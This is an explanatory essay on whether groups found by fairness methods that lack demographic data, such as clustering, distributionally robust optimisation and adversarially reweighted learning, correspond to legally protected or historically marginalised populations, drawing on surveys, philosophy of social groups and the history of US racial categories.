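# Do the groups found by fairness methods without demographic data match marginalised populations?

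## Fairness methods that do not know who belongs to which group

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat some groups of people worse than others, and how to correct the systems that do. These systems score loan applicants, rank job candidates, flag benefit claims for checks and recognise faces. Most fairness methods require data on each person's race, sex or similar characteristic, but a smaller set works without this information. Some of these search the data for people whom a model serves badly, and others train the model so that no sizeable group can fare much worse than the rest. The people singled out in this way may belong to a group that discrimination law protects or that institutions have long excluded, or they may share nothing that anyone outside the data would recognise.

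### Measuring fairness when the groups are known

An ordinary fairness audit sorts people by a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on the basis of which discrimination law forbids certain unequal treatment. The auditor then compares the groups on a bias metric, which is any quantity the auditor chooses, such as the error rate or the share of people whom the model labels high risk.

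One widely used criterion is demographic parity, which requires the same rate of favourable outcomes in every group. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics*, write it as

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

where Ŷ is the model's decision (1 for a granted loan) and A is the protected attribute. If a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7. That falls short of the four-fifths (0.8) that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses as a rule of thumb. Demographic parity ignores whether the groups differ in their qualifications. Another criterion, equalized odds, takes account of true outcomes: among people who would repay, every group must have the same chance of approval, and likewise among people who would default. The criteria can conflict. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic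 Fairness* (2026) explains, when groups differ in how often the true outcome occurs, a model can satisfy equalized odds and also give scores that mean the same thing for every group only in very restricted cases. Which group looks badly served therefore depends partly on the metric.

All of these comparisons need group labels. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and found the lowest accuracy for women with darker skin. They could show this because they had a skin-type label for each face.

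### Why the labels are missing

Privacy law is one reason fairness methods may have to work without demographic data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, and to genetic, biometric and health data. *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) describes processing such data as prohibited in principle, with strict exceptions. Some sectors have their own limits. US creditors must lend fairly without collecting or using an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, according to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

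Companies are more cautious about demographic data than the law requires. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations. Virtually all the companies that gathered their own data had gender and age, which the GDPR does not class as special category data, and often used them to look for bias. Few practitioners had race data outside employment, healthcare and the occasional financial service, so most did not try to test for racial bias. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said one interviewee in social media. Few interviewees thought the GDPR ruled out such data entirely, but companies generally chose to avoid the risk.

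People also decline to give demographic data. LinkedIn invites its US members to state their race or ethnicity, and about 6% have done so, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). These members chose to answer, so their experience of the site may not represent everyone's. The company tried to correct for this statistically and recovered the direction of the bias, but had trouble establishing its size. People's reluctance depends on who is asking and why. In a UK government survey, the *Demographic Data Survey Full Report*, most respondents said they would be comfortable giving demographic data to a third-party organisation that helps others check the fairness of their systems. Respondents were least positive about telling a large technology company their sexuality so that it could check its advertising.

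### Three ways to proceed without labels

Leaving the protected attribute out of the data does not prevent a model from treating groups differently, because other features carry much of the same information. A feature that is correlated with a protected attribute is called a proxy. For example, postcode is a proxy for ethnicity where people of the same origin tend to live near one another. Researchers use three main approaches when group labels are missing: they infer the attribute, protect every group above some size or of some kind, or discover groups by clustering.

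Inference methods deliberately use proxies for group membership. LinkedIn uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines US census figures on surnames and places to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each of six racial or ethnic categories. The company then computes a weighted average outcome for each group, Σpᵢyᵢ / Σpᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that person i belongs to the group and yᵢ is that person's outcome. Nobody is assigned to a single category, so someone with a 0.7 probability of belonging to a group counts as seven-tenths of a member.

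Such estimates can mislead. Kenfack and colleagues cite a study of mortgage data in which using approximated race made the disparity look larger than it was. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) points out that comparing majority Spanish-speaking with majority English-speaking postcodes can miss bias against Latine people who live in the English-speaking ones. Papageorgiou raises a legal difficulty, arguing that an inferred ethnicity counts as sensitive data under the GDPR even when the inference is wrong. Still, an auditor who uses inference knows which population the audit is about, but is uncertain who belongs to it.

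In the other two families of methods, the population itself is unknown, so it is unclear who the groups represent. These methods are demographic-unaware, meaning they use no protected attribute to train a model or to find groups. A found group is a set of people or records that such a method singles out.

Methods that protect every group draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. In machine learning, this means choosing the model that performs best for the group it serves worst. Without predefined groups, the method must protect a range of possible ones, such as every group above a minimum share of the population, or every group that a simple rule can pick out from the recorded features. Many of these methods give extra weight in training to people on whom the model makes large errors, so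 the group they find consists of people with high errors or high weights.

Clustering groups similar records together. In k-means, a common version, an analyst chooses the number of clusters and the computer places that many centre points among the records. It assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The analyst can then compare a bias metric between clusters as if they were demographic groups. Bogen calls this approach cohort discovery and reports that Amazon researchers used a form of it on the voice assistant Alexa, grouping speakers by the system's expected performance for them. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) applied clustering to a government system.

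### Twelve loan applicants

A small invented example shows what a clustering method delivers. A lender uses a model to accept or refuse twelve applicants, and knows the postcode area, age and job type of each but not their ethnicity or sex. (Age is itself a protected attribute in US credit law, so the method is blind to some protected attributes and not to all.) Experts later review every file by hand and decide which of the model's decisions were wrong. Clustering on the three recorded features gives this result:

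| Cluster | Postcode area | Ages | Job type | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | East | 23–31 | hourly paid | 3 of 4 |
| B | West | 38–47 | salaried | 1 of 4 |
| C | East | 52–63 | self-employed | 0 of 4 |

The method flags the four people in cluster A, for whom the model is wrong 75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for everyone else. Suppose three of the twelve applicants belong to an ethnic minority. All three may be in cluster A, or there may be one in each cluster. The lender's table and the method's output are the same in both cases, so the lender can't use them to tell which case is true.

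Three easily confused questions about cluster A each need different evidence: whether the performance gap is real, whether the four people match a protected population, and whether the gap reflects historical disadvantage.

A gap can arise by chance, especially when a method has searched several groups for one. If the model's four mistakes had fallen at random among the twelve applicants, one of the clusters of four would have contained at least three of them one time in five. A lender who wants to know whether the model really does worse on young, hourly paid people in the East should test it on new applicants of that description. This test does not use ethnicity, and if the gap appears again, it is worth fixing whoever the applicants are.

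To learn whether cluster A matches the minority, the lender needs ethnicity data from outside the table, either from the applicants or from another record. It can then compare the minority applicants with the members of the cluster. A randomly chosen group of four would contain one minority applicant on average, so finding one in cluster A is not evidence of a match. The gap in error rates is not evidence of a match either, because even a large, real gap may affect people who have only a short credit record in common.

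Whether a gap reflects historical discrimination depends on its cause. Suppose all three minority applicants are in cluster A and the gap persists. The cause might be that lenders avoided their district for decades and left little data on its residents, or that a programmer entered weekly wages as monthly ones. Past discrimination can also shape a decision that contains no error by the model's own standard. Kenfack and colleagues describe a hiring rule that uses criminal records but not race. Where the police have discriminated, equally qualified applicants have different records, so the rule passes the effects of the policing on to hiring. An auditor who looked only for clusters with high error rates could miss this.

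### Correspondence and coverage

Researchers make two kinds of claims for these methods, about correspondence and about coverage. Correspondence is the degree to which a group found by a method contains the same people as a population defined independently of that method. Coverage is a guarantee that a population is served no worse than some bound, and it can hold even if no one finds that population.

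- *Coverage:* a model errs on 50 of 1,000 applicants, so its error rate on any group of 250 or more cannot exceed 20%, even if every error falls inside that group.
- *Correspondence:* a method picks out 250 of the 1,000 applicants, and 240 of them turn out to belong to an ethnic minority with 260 members.

The coverage example involves no search for groups. Its bound follows from arithmetic and protects any large minority, whoever its members are. It does not protect a minority of 40, since the model could be wrong about all of them and still make only 50 mistakes. If the groups a method finds closely match marginalised populations, the lender knows where to look, but the match does not limit how badly the model treats the people in those groups.

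### How the surveys classify and judge the methods

Carolyn Ashurst and Adrian Weller published an early survey, *Fairness Without Demographic Data*, in 2023. According to Kenfack and colleagues, it covers collecting demographic data, protecting that data, and alternatives such as inferring it or training models without it. Their own survey, a year later, sorts techniques by whether the protected attribute is replaced by a proxy, missing, noisy, or available only under privacy safeguards. Wang and colleagues divide the methods into six groups: Rawlsian fairness, adversarial learning (which trains two models against each other), proxy demographic information, help from third parties, individual fairness (similar people should receive similar outcomes) and fairness under unawareness (leaving the attribute out).

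Both of the later surveys discuss clustering mainly as a source of proxy attributes, which assumes that clusters overlap with demographic groups. Kenfack and colleagues call this "a strong assumption", and Wang and colleagues note that the overlap is not guaranteed. Bogen writes that clusters may have no correlation with demographic characteristics, that k-means can produce unstable or meaningless groups, and that cohort discovery cannot establish whether a system is unfair to a specific protected population. Both surveys also describe a different risk with methods that protect the worst-served. The "least advantaged group" may consist mostly of misclassified records, including outliers and noise, and extra attention to them may not help people who are disadvantaged in the ordinary sense.

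The evidence that demographic-unaware methods work comes largely from experiments on data that includes demographic labels. Researchers take a dataset that records race or sex, hide that column during training, and use it afterwards to score the result. With the Adult dataset, drawn from the US census, one team hid gender, trained a model using age, marital status and family relationship, and then measured fairness between men and women. Others report accuracy for the combination of race and sex where it is lowest. Some methods need the hidden column before scoring. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the mistakes of a first, weaker model, usually needs protected attributes in its tuning data to perform well.

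Kenfack and colleagues object that an organisation that cannot use demographic labels in training often cannot use them in testing either, for the same reason, so it could not repeat the check. Wang and colleagues add that deleting the demographic column from a dataset is a poor simulation of missing data, because people who withhold their details may differ from people who give them.

These experiments also do not test directly whether the groups a method finds match labelled ones. Wang and colleagues tabulate 31 methods with the measures used to evaluate each, which include overall accuracy, accuracy for the worst-served group and gaps between labelled groups. None of them measures overlap between found groups and labelled ones. Without that measure, it is hard to interpret results such as those for K-SMOTE, a method that clusters the records, discards those near the cluster boundaries,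 and creates artificial examples of whichever outcome is rare in each cluster. Its developers found that this can narrow the gaps between real demographic groups, and Kenfack and colleagues take such work as a sign that clustering can identify groups whose attributes are unknown. However, narrower gaps do not show that the clusters match those groups, because rebalancing rare outcomes throughout the data could help a minority whose members are scattered evenly across all the clusters.

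## What makes a group socially meaningful or historically marginalised

Before anyone can check whether the clusters from a method such as K-SMOTE match marginalised populations, they have to say which populations they mean. Words like "protected", "disadvantaged" and "marginalised" are easy to use interchangeably, but they rest on four different criteria:

- *Legal protection:* a protected attribute defines the group.
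- *Social salience:* perceived membership of the group shapes how people treat one another across many areas of life.
- *Documented history:* records show that institutions or other people excluded or subordinated the group.
- *Worse present treatment:* the system under study does worse by the group than by others on some bias metric.

A method that searches for badly served people looks only for worse present treatment. To count as a marginalised population, the group it finds must also meet at least one of the other criteria, and showing this requires evidence from outside the method.

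Legal protection is the simplest criterion to apply, though it varies from place to place. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) lists the protected classes in US law as race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, age and disability. The European Convention on Human Rights, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also names language, political opinion, social origin and property, and ends with "other status". Both lists consist of attributes, so they cover men as well as women and majorities as well as minorities. Social salience is less simple, and philosophers disagree about what it involves.

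### Social groups and mere classifications

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Five Faces of Oppression* (reprinted in 2014), distinguishes social groups from aggregates, which sort people by any attribute, such as eye colour, make of car or street. A social group, in her sense, differs from at least one other group in its cultural forms, practices or way of life, and its members have an affinity with one another because of similar experience. A shared attribute doesn't define a social group. For example, some people with fairly light skin identify as Black, and Young holds that Black Americans are a social group because they identify with a social status and with the history that this status produced.

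Young was responding to the philosopher George Sher, who wrote that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, so giving special attention to racial or sexual groups is favouritism. Sher is right about the number of combinations, since even the twelve loan applicants in the earlier example form 4,095 different groups of one or more people. Young answered that hardly any such combination is a social group, because nothing connects its members except the act of classifying them.

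By this standard, every cluster starts out as an aggregate. K-means groups people whose recorded features are close, even if they have nothing else in common. An aggregate can still contain the same people as a social group, but the clustering can't show whether it does. For example, the people who live on six particular streets may turn out to be most of a city's Somali community.

People may come to see themselves as a group only after others treat them as one. Young gives the example of people in Vichy France who were so assimilated that they had no specifically Jewish identity until the authorities and others marked them out as Jews. *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups* (2020) argues that her account produces arbitrary and inconsistent categories. Her list of oppressed groups does mix different kinds of group, since it includes American Indians as well as old people, whose common way of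 life is hard to describe.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Private Discrimination* (2006), avoids this problem because his definition doesn't require group members to share a way of life. He calls a group socially salient if being seen as a member makes an important difference to how people deal with one another in many different settings. Apparent sex, race and religion qualify. Skill at making widgets doesn't, because it matters to almost nobody except a widget manufacturer. Green eyes don't qualify either, because they are easy to see but make almost no difference to how people treat each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives musical and culinary tastes as examples of traits that don't define socially salient groups. These examples are relevant to clustering because many companies hold data on what their customers listen to and eat.

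This definition depends on whether others perceive someone as a member of the group. Gay people in a homophobic society have good reason to hide their sexuality, so it may affect few of their dealings with others, but people will behave differently towards anyone they believe to be gay. Membership may even mean little to the members themselves. Lippert-Rasmussen gives the example of South Africans under apartheid who grew up thinking of themselves as white, until facts about their ancestry emerged and the authorities came to regard them as coloured.

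Salience is a matter of degree and depends on how much perceived membership matters in each setting and in how many settings it matters. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that the boundary is therefore fuzzy. Young, hourly paid people from the east of a city are a borderline case, because landlords and lenders may be wary of them while doctors take no notice. He says that people whom insurers disfavour because of their genes are "at least not presently" a salient group.

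He also doubts that salience makes unequal treatment any worse in itself. Discrimination against everyone with an ancestor from Inverness would probably lack the hatred and supremacist ideas that accompany racial discrimination, but he regards that difference as contingent. On this view, when an auditor finds that a badly served group is not salient, the word "discrimination" may not fit, but the treatment may still be unacceptable.

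A group can be salient for Lippert-Rasmussen, or a social group for Young, without being worse off than others. The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, builds hierarchy into her definition of race. A group is racialised in a given context, she proposes, if all of the following hold:

- People observe or imagine that its members have bodily features that indicate ancestry in a particular region.
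- The prevailing ideology treats those features as a sign that the members belong in a social position that is in fact subordinate or privileged.
- Their being marked in this way plays a role in their systematic subordination or privilege.

White Americans are therefore also a racialised group, but a privileged one. Where people recognise a common ancestry but attach no systematic advantage or disadvantage to it, Haslanger suggests speaking of an ethnic group instead. She intends the definition as a tool for opposing injustice and doesn't claim that it captures what people ordinarily mean by race. In a later draft, she lists Saul's view that race and gender are not hierarchical as one of the main challenges to her account.

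Her definition requires more than overlap. Suppose a cluster of wrongly refused loan applicants consists almost entirely of one ethnic minority. This shows who was harmed, but not whether ideas about their ancestry played any part in the lender's decisions or in the circumstances that produced their credit records.

### Where the criteria disagree

For any two of these criteria, a group can meet one without meeting the other. Working-class people, for example, are on Young's list of oppressed groups. They are also a salient group, since a person's apparent class plausibly affects how teachers, employers and judges treat them. But class is not on the US list of protected classes.

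The law often protects groups with no history of marginalisation, because it covers everyone who has a race or a sex. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued her employer, the Ohio Department of Youth Services, after it passed her over for promotion in favour of a lesbian woman and later demoted her. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in June 2025 that a plaintiff from a majority group does not have to meet a higher standard of evidence, according to CUPA-HR, an association for human resources staff in US higher education. Heterosexual people have this protection even though they have no history of being excluded for their sexuality.

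A group can also have legal protection and fare no worse than others under a particular system. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, became notorious for having a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, as Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes recount in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2019). Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it rated Black defendants high risk more often. The ban on racial discrimination also covers the white defendants, who fared better on this metric.

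A group that was marginalised in the past can lose its social salience, or remain a distinct group but no longer be treated badly. Haslanger notes that Italians, Germans and the Irish were once racialised groups in the United States and no longer are. Records of their exclusion survive, but being perceived as Irish now changes few encounters. Young describes Roman Catholics in the United States as a distinct social group but "no longer an oppressed group", so an auditor has little reason to expect from their past that a present-day lending model will fail them.

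Finally, people who belong to no salient group can still get worse treatment. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines an employer who favours applicants with green eyes. Applicants with brown or blue eyes lose out because of a trait no other employer cares about. A group found by a fairness method may be in the same position, since the method establishes only that one system serves these people badly.

### Race as a changing set of categories

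An auditor who uses race as the standard of comparison must still decide what counts as race. Racial categories have changed repeatedly, through a process that the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant call racial formation. Carbado and Harris, in *New Racial Preferences*, quote their definition of it as the process by which racial categories are "created, inhabited, transformed and destroyed". This happens through what Omi and Winant call racial projects, which both interpret what race means and distribute resources along racial lines. For example, the early US census counted each enslaved person as three-fifths of a person, and the totals determined how many seats each state had in Congress.

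Courts have also helped define racial groups. A US law of 1790 opened citizenship to any "free white person", which left judges to decide who was white. Benthall and Haynes describe two rulings. In 1922, judges ruled that Takao Ozawa, who was Japanese, could not become a citizen because he was not Caucasian. In 1923, judges ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, could not become a citizen because he was not white, even though he counted as Caucasian.

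*Racial Formation* (Omi and Winant, 1994) begins with a more recent case. Susie Guillory Phipps sued Louisiana in 1982–83 to change her official classification from black to white, and lost. A 1970 state law classified anyone with at least one thirty-second "Negro blood" as black. Her lawyer called as a witness a retired professor, who cited research that most white people in Louisiana have at least one-twentieth Black ancestry. That is above the law's threshold, so if the research was right, the law as written would have made most of the state's white residents black.

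A change in procedure can alter a group as much as a change in law. In 1960 the US census began asking people to state their own race, which interviewers had previously decided. The American Indian population grew by 255% between 1960 and 1990, and Omi's *The Changing Meaning of Race* attributes the increase to changes in how people identified themselves.

### Which dimension of race?

Self-identification and an interviewer's judgement are two of several things that "race" can refer to. The sociologist Wendy Roth (2016), in *The multiple dimensions of race*, separates them and warns that the choice between them can significantly affect findings of racial inequality. Hanna and colleagues adapt her scheme for fairness research:

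| Dimension | What it records | What it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How people describe their own race in their own words | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | The box people tick on a form | Population and health statistics |
| Observed race | The race that others believe a person to be | Discrimination, treatment by courts and police |
| Reflected race | The race that people think others assume them to be | Perceived discrimination |
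| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair and other features | Discrimination, residential segregation |

Roth's scheme also includes racial ancestry. Hanna and colleagues leave it out, noting that geneticists and others have criticised the use of "race" to describe genetic ancestry.

The claim that a cluster matches race is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies which dimension of race they mean. Suppose a method finds a group of 100 bank customers, of whom 60 tick "Hispanic" on a form but a bank clerk would see only 35 as Hispanic. The group is mostly Hispanic by self-classification but not by observed race. The lower figure is relevant if the concern is that clerks treat Hispanic customers badly, while the bank needs the higher one to compare its customers with census figures.

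The dimensions can also change in response to the outcomes under study. Hanna and colleagues cite work by Saperstein and Penner, who found that people may become more likely to "lighten" their race in surveys after gaining income, and may "darken" it after unemployment or prison. If so, a fairness method could find a group of people with prison records that overlaps with a racial category partly because prison had changed how they described themselves.

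Researchers may know little about the labels they rely on. For example, when ProPublica's journalists analysed the COMPAS tool, they took each defendant's race from Broward County Sheriff's Office records in Florida. The office used the categories Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other, which resemble those of the census except that they treat Hispanic as a race and omit Pacific Islanders. When Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, how the county had assigned people to these categories, he did not know. Police may record race from a person's own statement, another state record or an officer's impression. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told Hanna and colleagues that one person's race can vary between records within one jurisdiction.

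This matters because researchers often test demographic-unaware methods on the COMPAS data, which doesn't show whether officers assigned the race labels by sight or defendants chose their own. If a method finds a group in which 80% of the defendants are labelled "Black", the group could therefore match either self-classification or observed race, which is well suited to studying how police and courts treat people.

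### When the category itself may be at fault

A defender of clustering can object that a poor match may result from flaws in the official categories, which are products of politics and bureaucracy. Benthall and Haynes write that racial statistics "do not reflect a stable 'ground truth'", and they propose inferring race-like groups from patterns of segregation instead. Official categories are also coarse. Omi points out that immrants from Jamaica, Ethiopia and Trinidad are placed in a single Black category in the United States, whatever they think of the grouping, and that a policy may affect Cubans and Salvadorans differently although both count as Hispanic. A cluster of recent Salvadoran immigrants would match "Hispanic" poorly because it would miss most Hispanic people, but it would still be a real population with its own problems.

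Hanna and colleagues reply that although race is a social construction, "race still has power". Employers, landlords and police officers act on the categories they have, so those categories determine how people are treated. Phipps's classification rested on a dubious fraction, but it still went on her birth certificate. People also adopt the categories for themselves. Omi cites estimates that 75 to 90% of those who tick "Black" on US forms could tick a multiracial box if there were one. But when the Census Bureau tested such a box in 1996, only 1% of the whole sample identified as multiracial.

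The objection is sound when it leads to a further test. An auditor who suspects that "Hispanic" is too broad can compare the cluster with people of Salvadoran origin, and one who suspects that self-classification is the wrong dimension can collect data on observed race. The objection fails as a general defence of found groups, because if every mismatch were the category's fault, no result could count against a claim of correspondence. A cluster of people who had recently moved house would then qualify as well as any other. A category also still matters to the people it governs, whatever its history. If a lender corrects its model for an inferred group without checking the effect on people whom others treat as Black, those people may be no better off.

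### What each criterion requires as evidence

- *Legal protection* requires a statute and an attribute. The auditor identifies the law that applies to the system and then shows that members of the found group share an attribute on its list. Age may already be in the data. Postcode is not on the US list, so a cluster defined by postcode needs outside data on, say, national origin.
- *Social salience* requires evidence from many settings, which the records of a single lender or court can't supply. Surveys can show how people perceive the group's members. So can experiments in which researchers send employers similar applications under different names. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has argued that such experiments can't isolate the effect of race, but for salience it is enough that employers respond differently to perceived membership.
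- *Documented history* requires laws, court rulings or institutional records that show exclusion, and a reason to think that today's members belong to the population in those documents. Changes in the categories make this harder to trace. A cluster that an algorithm has just produced has no past of its own, and can have one only through the people it shares with an older population.
- *Worse present treatment* requires a stated bias metric, a gap that appears again in new cases, and outcome records that deserve trust. Hanna and colleagues cite a survey of predictive policing, which uses past police data to forecast crime. In nine of the thirteen US jurisdictions it covered, the systems took in data from periods when the jurisdiction was under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. A model can agree closely with records like these and still treat a group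 badly.

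## Training for the worst-served people: which groups receive the extra weight

Methods that draw on Rawls use only one of the four criteria, whether people are treated worse now, and they judge this by the model's mistakes. They produce a model rather than a list of people, so the group they find is whoever received extra weight during training. Few papers report who those people were.

### A bound for every group above a minimum size

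Training ordinarily minimises the average loss, where a person's loss is a number that is higher when the model's prediction for them is worse. A small group adds little to the average, so a model can serve it badly and still have a low average loss. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) showed that this problem can get worse with each round of training. For example, if a speech recogniser often gets some people's accents wrong, they stop using it, the company then has less data on them, and the next version is worse for them. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds of ordinary training one had almost no users left.

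Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), needs one fact about the unknown groups: a minimum share of the population, α, that each of them makes up. A small invented example shows how so little information can protect a group. Suppose a model has these losses on ten people:

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

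The average loss is 0.6. If α is 0.3, every group has at least three members. The three largest losses average (0.8 + 1.5 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.43, so no group of three can have a higher mean. Nor can a larger group, since adding people with smaller losses lowers the average; the four largest losses average 1.2. Training that reduces the mean of the three largest losses therefore lowers the upper limit on the mean loss of every such group. In *Alpha and Prejudice*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) state the general rule that if no group's share is smaller than α, the mean of the largest α share of losses is at least as high as the mean loss of the worst-served group.

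The ceiling holds whoever the minority is:

| Members of the minority | Their mean loss | How many are among H, I and J |
|---|---|---|
| H, I, J | 1.43 | 3 |
| D, G, I | 0.73 | 1 |
| A, C, E | 0.20 | 0 |

In all three cases the method concentrates on H, I and J. In the last case they all belong to the majority, so the group given extra weight doesn't match the minority, but the minority's mean loss is still under the ceiling. A group smaller than α can exceed the ceiling, as I and J do with a mean loss of 1.75 together.

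Hashimoto and colleagues use a smoother version of the same idea. They consider every way of reweighting the data that stays within a set distance of the original weights, and train the model against the worst of them:

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)], where D(Q‖P) ≤ r and r = (1/α − 1)²

Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ(θ; Z) is the loss on a record Z, P is the original data distribution and Q is a reweighted one. The distance D is the chi-squared divergence. To calculate it for ten people, we divide each person's new weight by their old one, subtract 1, square the result and average over all ten.

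With α at 0.3, the permitted distance r is 5.44. Dividing all the weight equally among any three people gives a distance of 2.33, which is within that limit, so the worst-case loss is at least the mean loss of any group of three. Dividing it equally between any two people gives a distance of 4, which is also within the limit, so the bound is at least 1.75 when 1.43 would have been enough. Li and colleagues prove that the chi-squared bound is never lower than the mean of the largest α share of losses.

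Searching through all these reweightings would be slow, but the worst case has an equivalent form, called the dual, that is easier to compute:

min over η of { C · √(E_P[(ℓ(θ; Z) − η)₊²]) + η }

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, and C is a constant that grows as α shrinks. Anyone whose loss is below the threshold η has no influence on the model, and everyone else has influence in proportion to how far their loss exceeds it. If η is 0.5 in the example, A to G have no influence, and H, I and J have excesses of 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5. J has five times the influence of H and more than half of the total. The losses change as the model changes, so different people may cross the threshold and the found group can change throughout training.

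Li and colleagues suggest that an organisation without demographic data estimate α using a survey technique called randomised response. Each participant secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, the participant flips again and says "female" for heads or "male" for tails. If a share α of participants are women, the expected share of "female" answers is β = ¾α + ¼(1 − α), so α = 2β − ½. When 40% say "female", the estimate is 30% women. The organisation learns the share of women, which is all that DRO requires, without learning which participants are women.

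### When high losses pick out a group

DRO can sometimes single out a real group. Hashimoto and colleagues expect their bound to be tight when everyone within a group has the same loss, because the threshold then separates the worst-served group from the rest. The bound gets tighter as differences in loss between groups grow relative to differences within them. Checking how a dataset's losses vary within and between groups requires the group labels that the method is meant to do without.

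Conversely, a group can do well on average but have some members with very high losses. If those members make up a share α of the population, DRO gives them the extra weight, even though their group is well served overall.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on text autocompletion, using tweets in African-American English and in Standard American English. Paid online workers retyped tweets in one of the dialects using an autocomplete system, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. With DRO instead of ordinary training, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share who would continue rose from 0.7 to 0.85. These figures come from a simulation of user numbers based on the workers' answers. They also describe results for a dialect rather than its speakers, since the workers were typing tweets assigned to them.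 They are evidence that the system improved for text in that dialect, but they don't show which tweets received the extra weight.

Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the minorities implied by DRO "may differ from well-specified demographic groups" known to suffer from historical and social bias. Later researchers have nevertheless tested it mostly on data from such uses.

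Small groups, often the ones an auditor is worried about, are particularly difficult to protect. If a classifier is wrong about 10% of people and α is 5%, the worst possible group consists entirely of mistakes. Its error rate is 100%, so the bound gives no useful information about any real group. Martinez and colleagues prove a related result in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*. For standard losses, there is a minimum group size below which the best solution is a trivial classifier that gives everyone the same prediction, so protecting every conceivable small group can produce a useless model.

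Noisy records cause a different failure. If a clerk enters the wrong outcome for someone, an accurate model will seem to make a large error on that record, and DRO will give the record extra weight. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that high-loss outliers can easily resemble a minority group, and they leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

Later tests suggest that DRO can severely harm the worst-served group, which it is designed to help. In *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*, Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) ran DRO on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. Accuracy for the worst-served racial group averaged 36.6%, compared with 59.5% for logistic regression, a standard model with no fairness adjustment. Both figures varied widely between random splits of the data, with standard deviations of 17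 and 9 percentage points respectively. Barrainkua and colleagues blame DRO's over-reliance on outliers for the low accuracy.

### Limiting the search to groups that a rule can describe

One way to avoid giving extra weight to bad records is to give it only to people whom a simple rule can pick out. Randomly scattered wrong labels follow no such rule, whereas members of a real population may share recorded features. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) built a method on this idea, which they call computational identifiability, in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. A group is computationally identifiable if one function in a given family of yes-or-no functions returns yes for every member and no for everyone else. The functions can use a person's recorded features and the outcome label, such as whether the person repaid a loan.

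The idea comes from earlier research on auditing many overlapping groups at once. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires a model's scores to match actual outcome rates within every identifiable group. If the model gives some members of a group a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of those members should repay. Michael Kearns and colleagues studied subgroup fairness, which applies a chosen fairness criterion to combinations of attributes, to prevent what they called fairness gerrymandering. For example, a lender that approves only Black men and white women might have equal approval rates for each race and each sex while refusing every Black woman.

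As Lahoti and colleagues note, this earlier work assumes that the protected attributes are among the recorded features. If the data include race and sex, a very simple rule can pick out Black women. Otherwise, a rule can pick them out only through proxies, and any guarantee about identifiable groups covers Black women only to the extent that the proxies identify them. Whether a group is identifiable therefore depends on the dataset, and somebody has to check.

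Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) trains two models in turn. The learner makes the predictions, while the adversary assigns a weight to each person. Training adjusts the learner to reduce the weighted loss and the adversary to increase it:

min over θ of max over φ of Σᵢ λᵢ · ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here h_θ is the learner, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and label of person i, and λᵢ is the person's weight. The adversary, whose parameters are φ, produces a score fᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of the n people, and the weight is

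λᵢ = 1 + n · fᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼ

The 1 keeps everyone in training, whereas A to G dropped out in the DRO example. If four people have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8.

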